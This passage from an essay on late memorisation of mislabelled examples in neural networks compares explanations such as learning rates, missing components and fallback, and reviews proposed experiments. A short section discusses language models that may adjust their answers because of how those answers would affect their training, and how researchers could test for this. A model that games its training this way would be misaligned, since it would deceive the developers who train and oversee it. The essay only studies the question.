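Ibrahim and Cheng do not want to ban such words, but their main concern is that human comparisons limit which ideas researchers pursue. Late memorisation is a good example. A researcher who believes that the network gives up will look for the moment when it does, while one who thinks in terms of rates will measure how much of each wrong answer the network has already stored at step 1,000, when the accuracy curve does not yet show any memorisation.

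### Purposes invented afterwards

A related mistake is to treat the purpose of a feature in a trained network as an explanation of how it arose. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra uses the title phrase for methods that analyse the final network without considering how it developed. A structure in that network may be useful, but it may also be a side effect of training, or a leftover that had a function only at an earlier stage.

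Saphra's later essay, *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, illustrates this with an African bird whose eggs have elaborate markings that vary from mother to mother. European scientists assumed that the markings were camouflage. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton proposed instead that they help the bird tell its own eggs from those that cuckoo finches lay in its nest. Later evidence supported Swynnerton. When such birds spread to islands without these parasites, their eggs lose the markings over generations, which camouflage would not explain.

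The essay's next example is attention heads in BERT that link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Across 25 models trained from different random seeds, the strength of this structure did not correlate significantly with grammatical ability, even though the heads' purpose seemed obvious and removing them from a finished model did more damage than removing other heads.

The role of these heads was clearer from the training history. The structure appeared abruptly at about step 20,000, and grammatical ability jumped soon afterwards. Both changes came earlier when researchers encouraged the structure during training, and grammatical ability remained poor when they suppressed it. Researchers who looked only at the finished models could have overstated the heads' role or dismissed it.

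The fallback explanation also starts from a plausible purpose for a network's exceptions. In a finished network, they reduce the loss on cases the rule cannot handle. But this does not establish that training added them because the rule failed, or that it began adding them only after the rule had failed.

Du and colleagues followed their networks throughout training, and both the fallback and the rate explanation fit the resulting curves. Looking at checkpoints helps, but it doesn't settle which explanation is right, since, as Saphra says, causal claims require interventions. Du and colleagues call the two parts of the run the "generalization stage" and the "memorization stage". These names accurately describe what the network outputs, but they could suggest that it only generalises in the first stage and only memorises in the second.

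### Models that know about training

Large language models are a harder case because they may represent facts about their own training. Their training data includes text about how developers train such models, and a prompt can add details. A model could in principle give an answer because of how it represents that answer's effect on its future weights.

Researchers can test claims of this kind, for example by telling a model in some conversations, but not in others, that developers will train on its answers. If the model had a goal that depended on training, it should behave differently in the two cases, and it should reach the same result in other ways when researchers block its usual one. Expressions of reluctance would be weaker evidence. Ibrahim and Cheng point out that a model may have learned to produce them from training on human-like traits, and that apparent deception may be role-play.

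Even if a language model passed such tests, that would not explain why small classifiers fit noise late. Du and colleagues' addition network trained only on sums, so it had no text from which to learn what a label or a training run is. It still gave the true answers for thousands of steps before it gave the wrong ones.

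## Which experiments could tell the explanations apart?

Researchers have to change something in training that should have a different effect under the rate explanation than under the fallback explanation, because accuracy curves alone are not enough to tell the two apart.

Biderman and colleagues propose that someone who understands why training produces a behaviour should be able to predict it before the run ends, intervene to change how it develops, and eventually design a procedure that gives a chosen result. They consider these abilities necessary signs of understanding but not sufficient, since a curve fitted to past runs can predict well without explaining anything. They cite the Pythia team's prediction about the order of text as a good example, because the team stated it in advance and researchers refined the method after the first null result.

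### Predictions in advance

The table gives a prediction for each explanation under six manipulations. The numbers come from the solvable model with 1,000 examples and 5% of the labels flipped, where memorisation begins at $t \approx 642$. "Random search" means blind trial and error.

| Manipulation | Different rates | Competing solutions | Missing component | Random search | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
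| Double the dataset and use all of it at every step | Onset doubles | Later onset; the rule is more likely to win | Same wait for the component, then as for rates | Longer wait, varying widely between runs | Little change once the network has the rule |
| Copy one wrong-labelled example $k$ times | Onset falls as $1/k$ | Earlier, at the expense of the rule | Earlier, but not before the component exists | No fixed relation to $k$ | Not before the rule has failed |
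| Make all labels random | Fitting begins at once, slowly | Fitting begins at once, with no rival | Same start-up wait as with true labels | Longer wait, because fewer solutions fit | Added delay while training looks for a rule |
| Give the exceptions a simple rule | Much earlier (642 → about 14) | A second rule wins over memorising | Earlier if the component already exists | Earlier, because more solutions fit | A second rule and little memorising |
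| Add new exceptions late | Same delay after adding them | Longer if the rule has grown stronger | Shorter once the component exists | Same average wait | Shorter once training has turned to memorising |
| Track the wrong answers before onset | Growth from the first step | Growth that depends on the rival solution | Little growth until the component forms | No trend | No growth until the rule has failed |

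The fallback column is the least certain, because "looks for a rule first" does not specify how long the search lasts or what counts as failure. A supporter could adjust the explanation to allow almost any onset of memorisation, but it would then predict nothing about timing.

### Dataset size and exposures

In diffusion models, Bonnaire's and Favero's groups have already varied dataset size and exposures separately, and the onset followed dataset size. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, provide related measurements for classifiers. They trained small convolutional networks on 3,125 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, with true labels, with random labels, or with random pixels in place of the images. With a fixed batch size and learning rate, the number of epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy on $n$ images closely followed

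$$t_{95}(n) = a + \frac{b}{n}$$

The constant $b$ was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three conditions, while $a$ was 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels. With random labels, the formula gives about 59 epochs for the smallest dataset and 36 for the largest.

This is a problem for the simplest version of the rate explanation, in which the number of epochs would stay the same. Attri and Guth conclude that networks do not memorise unrelated examples independently, and that training on more of them can help. Converting epochs to steps suggests a simpler reading. An epoch takes $n/B$ steps with batches of $B$ images, so the network needs

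$$\frac{an + b}{B}$$

steps in total. The term $an/B$ grows in proportion to the dataset, as the rate explanation predicts. The term $b/B$ is a fixed start-up time, about 560 to 610 steps for batches of 128. A saddle point could produce it, or a component that the network needs for any kind of fitting.

On this reading, the same formula should hold when the batch size and learning rate both grow in proportion to the dataset. Attri and Guth also tried this, and the number of epochs again fell with dataset size for true and random labels. Random pixels were an exception, because networks trained on the larger sets did not finish memorising within 100 epochs.

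### When there is no rule to find

If training looks for a rule before it memorises, random labels should cause an added delay. In the solvable model they remove the delay before memorised answers appear, but the time needed to finish fitting increases. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped, the loss falls to a small value $\delta$ at about

$$t = \frac{n}{2b^2}\ln\frac{2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{\delta}$$

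where $b$ is again the strength of the private directions.

| Share of labels flipped | Onset | Time until the loss reaches 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 642 | 2,280 |
| 20% | 470 | 2,880 |
| 40% | 182 | 3,090 |
| 50% (random) | 0 | 3,110 |

*Phases of learning dynamics in artificial neural networks* (2021) reports that, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the training loss took longer to reach its minimum as the share of mislabelled images rose. The solvable model gives the same result without any search for a rule, so the delay alone doesn't show that the network searched longer for one. Researchers therefore need to measure when memorised answers first appear, as well as when fitting ends. Attri and Guth's start-up times hardly differed between true and random labels. This is some evidence against an added search, although they timed the end of fitting rather than the onset.

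*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* points out that if random labels never match an image's true class, the images still contain usable information about the labels. With two classes, every label would be the opposite of the true one. With ten, a network that recognised a frog could rule out "frog" and guess the label correctly one time in nine instead of one in ten.

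Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) allow for these chance matches in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. They vary the share of random labels in a solvable model from none to all, and score rule-following and recall separately. However, the model describes only the solution that minimises the loss, not how training reaches it. A finished network that follows the rule and recalls the exceptions is compatible with every column of the table.

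The most direct test of the fallback explanation so far uses rules of different difficulty. In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) trained diffusion models on grids of 36 black or white pixels. They divided each grid into equal-sized groups, each of which had to contain an even number of black pixels. At each checkpoint, they measured how many generated images obeyed the rule and how many exactly matched a training image.

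With 4,096 training images, the models learned the rule after about 1,000 steps for groups of two pixels, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. For groups of nine or more, they did not learn it within a million steps. Yet copying began after a similar number of steps whatever the group size. With $N$ training images, the onset was about

$$\tau_{\text{mem}} \approx 35\,N^{1.14}$$

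or 460,000 steps for 4,096 images. The models thus began to copy at about the same time whether they had followed the rule for more than 400,000 steps or had never learned it. If memorising were a response to a rule's failure, the onset should have depended on whether the rule worked. Models that generate the pixels one at a time, as GPT does with words, showed the same pattern with an earlier onset of about $2.1\,N^{0.97}$, or 6,700 steps.

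These images have no wrong labels, so the result does not show what happens when an example contradicts the rule. The "rule" the model learned may also be partly a memorised list of valid patterns. A group of three pixels has only four valid patterns, and Wang and colleagues found that new images were mostly new combinations of groups that had occurred in training.

There was also some evidence that copying competed with learning the rule. With groups of six, the models learned the rule from 4,096 images but not from 1,024 or 2,048, where copying began first. Copying may have removed the error that a model could have learned the rule from, but the smaller datasets also contained less evidence for it.

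Blocking memorisation would help to separate these possibilities, and Liu and Lu describe a network that allows this. A network for modular addition that uses the same weights for both inputs must give 5 + 9 and 9 + 5 the same answer. It therefore cannot fit wrong labels that differ between the two orders, but it can fit wrong labels that are the same for both. Training it on each kind of wrong label would show whether it learns the rule sooner when it cannot memorise.

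### Copying a wrong-labelled example

Suppose one flipped example occurs $k$ times among the 1,000, and the total number of flipped labels stays at 50. All the copies contribute to the same private weight, so the onset for that example is about

$$t_k \approx \frac{n}{k\,b^2}\ln 1.9$$

That is 642 for one copy, 214 for three and 64 for ten. This pattern alone would not refute the fallback explanation, because a supporter could say that more copies make the rule's failure more obvious. Weakening the rule gives a better test. If the shared feature's strength is $a = 0.1$ instead of 1, the model outputs the wrong label for examples with ten copies from the first step, before it has a rule that could fail. It still predicts the true class for the flipped examples that occur once.

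In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), Bordt and Pawelczyk show how to run this kind of experiment in a language model. They retrained a model with about 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens. The run included ten experiments, which together altered only 1.8% of the tokens. In one, they inserted the answers to benchmark questions between 4 and 144 times. This inflated final accuracy by about 1 percentage point for questions repeated 4 times and by 19 points for those repeated 144 times. Because these are final scores, they do not show how the number of copies affects when the gain begins.

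The same run also came close to what Biderman and colleagues mean by design. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to correct answers about some invented facts, then adjusted how many texts about those facts to include next. That probability ended at 0.05, against a target of 0.08.

Experiments that are combined may affect each other. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested for this by briefly training a checkpoint on the data for one experiment and measuring the outcomes of the others. They found no significant interactions among their experiments, although the method was not suitable for the one on verbatim recall. The method did detect interactions between benchmarks. Training on the answers to one set of science questions raised accuracy on a harder set by 6.2 points. A test of competing solutions would need the same check, because interactions between the solutions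 are part of what researchers want to measure.

Experiments that count copies of a passage in the training data also need a comparison with a model trained on no copies. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues removed passages that a model could recite from the training data, then trained a new model. When Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated this experiment with 1,000 passages, the new model still completed 74.4% of them. Many of the passages that the original model could recite were software licences and other boilerplate, so measuring when it began to recite them would mostly measure how quickly it learned common text.

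### Wrong labels and rare examples

Networks also learn some correctly labelled examples late, so lateness alone does not show that an example contradicted a rule. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) found a way to separate the two cases in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*. They trained a network on half of a training set until it had fitted every example, then continued training on the other half. For each example in the first half, they recorded when the network learned it and when, if ever, the network later forgot it for good.

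With 10% of the labels wrong, the network learned many wrong labels at the same time as correct ones but forgot the wrong ones much sooner. The table shows how well each measure identified the wrong labels, scored as the probability that it ranks a random mislabelled example as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Data | Learning time | Forgetting time | Both together |
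|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.865 | 0.926 |
| MNIST | 0.973 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

One experiment on rare examples used 20 classes, each with five subclasses of 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. The network learned the smaller subclasses later, as the rate explanation predicts for features supported by fewer examples. But subclass size had little to do with how soon the network forgot them.

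Their analysis of a linear model explains the difference. A mislabelled frog shares features with the correctly labelled frogs in the new half, so training on those frogs moves the model's output for it back towards "frog". A rare example shares little with the new data, so training on that data doesn't move its output consistently in one direction. Forgetting time therefore indicates whether a shared pattern opposes the memorised answer.

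Maini and colleagues found that a network trained with the Adam optimiser learned examples of different difficulty at about the same time, but forgetting time still identified the mislabelled examples. If the order of learning comes from differences in rates, Adam should weaken it by making those rates more equal. The fallback explanation does not predict this. The forgetting test can fail when the learning rate is very small, because a large network can then learn the new half of the data without forgetting the old half.

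### Exceptions with a rule of their own

Suppose the 50 flipped examples in the solvable model share an extra feature that no other example has. This feature is as strong as the main shared feature and also indicates the true class, so the model can reverse its answers on these examples by giving the extra feature a negative weight. All 50 examples contribute to that weight, and the model produces the flipped labels at about $t = 14$ instead of 642. It also gives flipped answers for new examples with the extra feature, so it has learned a second rule.

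The fallback explanation also predicts quick success here, because there is a second rule to find. A hard rule would be more informative, such as one that makes the exceptions' labels depend on a product of three inputs. The rate explanation predicts that the network would first store these exceptions individually, at about the same time as random exceptions. The fallback explanation predicts that it would memorise them later, after a search for the rule. Wang and colleagues' results favour the rate explanation, but their rule covered every example. Applying a hidden rule only to the exceptions would test the two explanations more directly.

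### Adding exceptions later

In the solvable model, a new flipped example takes about 642 time units to memorise whether it is added at the start or at $t$ = 5,000, because its private weight starts from zero either way. If memorising requires a component that forms during training, examples added later should be memorised faster. The fallback explanation also predicts this, because training has already turned to memorising by then.

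Huang, Yang and Potts found that later Pythia checkpoints memorised more from the same number of copies. Fixed rates cannot explain this, but a missing component or a fallback could. To test which, researchers could take a network that has already memorised one kind of exception, then train it on new exceptions of that kind and of another kind that depends on a different part of the input. If training had fallen back on memorising, the network should memorise both kinds quickly. If it had built a missing component for the familiar kind, it should memorise only that kind quickly.

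The added exceptions would have to keep recurring, because a model can forget text it sees only once. Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted batches of text once each, at several points in the run. The model's loss on a batch fell sharply, reached its lowest point about 25 steps later, and then returned to the level of a model that had never trained on it. The learning rate should also be the same at every insertion point, since a falling learning rate would slow memorisation whichever explanation is correct.

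### Moving a component earlier or later

The best evidence for a missing component comes from an experiment that changed when the component formed. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues ran the BERT experiment that Saphra's essay describes. They promoted or suppressed the grammatical attention heads with an extra term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

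Here $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the usual loss for filling in missing words, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between two grammatically linked words. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses this kind of attention and a negative one promotes it. These results are averages over three random seeds after 100,000 steps. The grammar score is accuracy on BLiMP.

| Treatment of the attention pattern | Loss on missing words | Grammar score |
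|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

The model scored lower on grammar when the pattern was suppressed, which suggests that grammatical ability depends on the pattern forming. But the penalty might also have harmed grammar more directly, by blocking information from related words no matter which attention heads carried it.

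The same runs suggest that solutions compete. When Chen and colleagues suppressed the grammatical pattern, the loss dropped sharply at about step 6,000, well before the usual drop. They attribute this early drop to a rival strategy. Brief suppression made the pattern form earlier and more strongly. But if suppression continued after the rival strategy appeared, the pattern never showed its usual sudden rise. Suppressing the pattern for 3,000 steps gave only a small benefit, which was no longer significant in longer runs.

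In *How a model got its weights* (2026), Sean Trott warns against relying on two curves that rise together, even though altering training is expensive. In a small Pythia model, some attention heads began to link an ambiguous word, such as "lamb", to a clue such as "marinated" just as the model began to distinguish the word's meanings. Trott and a co-author disabled these heads at every checkpoint. This made no difference early in training, because the model did not yet have the ability, but it reduced performance later. The effect was weaker in larger models, where other heads did similar work. This method shows when a model uses a component, but not whether the component's formation caused the ability to appear.

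For wrong labels, a good target would be the hundreds-digit heads in Du and colleagues' addition network, which mattered for the memorised sums but barely for the rule. Researchers could use a penalty to suppress these heads for the first 3,000 steps, then remove it well before memorisation usually begins, after step 5,000. If the network normally stores part of each wrong answer during those early steps, memorisation should begin later, as it does in the solvable model, where freezing the private weights until $t$ = 300 moves the onset from 642 to 942. If storage begins only after the rule has failed, as the fallback explanation suggests, the early penalty should make little difference.

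### Looking for memorisation before the onset

Accuracy changes only when the wrong label outscores every other answer. The output margin (the wrong label's score minus the true answer's) can start to change much earlier. In the solvable model at $t = 64$, a tenth of the way to the onset, the output is 0.78 for a flipped example and 0.90 for a new one. If outputs varied between examples with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 50 flipped examples would have a standard error of 0.04. The gap of 0.12 should then be detectable, but the gap of 0.01 at $t = 5$ would not be.

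A better comparison would train pairs of networks from the same starting weights on the same batches, giving one network in each pair the true labels for the exceptions and the other the wrong labels. Any early difference in the exceptions' margins, averaged over several pairs, must then come from the wrong labels. Researchers could also train probes to find the wrong label inside the network, using the controls described earlier.

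Some results suggest growth before the onset. In Wang and colleagues' diffusion models, the generated images moved closer to the training images before copying began, even among images that obeyed the rule and were not copies. The losses on training and held-out images separated only around the onset, so whether an experiment detects earlier growth depends on what it measures.

*Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation* (2021) describes a network trained on MNIST with 20,000 random labels. The randomly labelled examples contributed heavily to the weight updates throughout training, which the paper takes as evidence that the network learned them at the same time as the easy ones. This is weaker evidence, because an example's large contribution to the updates does not show how much of its label the network has stored.

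Liu and Lu separated the rule from the exceptions another way. After training, they replaced every neuron's response function with its mirror image or with a squaring function. Accuracy on unseen sums stayed the same or improved, while accuracy on the wrong labels fell. Repeating the replacement at every checkpoint could show how each part develops. The most important cell in the table is still empty, because none of these studies tracked the wrong label's margin from the first step in a network that learned the rule first.

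### Explanations that can both be true

The table's row on dataset size has the most evidence, which favours the different-rates explanation. Studies have measured when networks finish fitting random labels, but few have measured when they start. Chen and colleagues' intervention supports the missing-component explanation, but it concerned grammar, not memorisation. None of these studies tests the $1/k$ prediction for wrong labels or the hidden rule for exceptions, or compares the two kinds of late exception.

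Several of the explanations could hold in the same run. Attri and Guth's formula is consistent with a fixed wait for some component, followed by memorisation at a rate that depends on the amount of data. Explanations based on rates and on competition are also compatible, since the rates determine which solution gets ahead. Chen and colleagues found signs of both a missing component and a rival strategy in one model.

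Blind search is harder to combine with steady growth before the onset, unless the search is a separate stage in which the network is stuck behind a barrier. The fallback explanation conflicts with the rate explanation only in its strong form, where the network starts storing the exceptions after the rule has failed. A weaker form, where the rule's failure only speeds up memorisation, is already part of the rate explanation.
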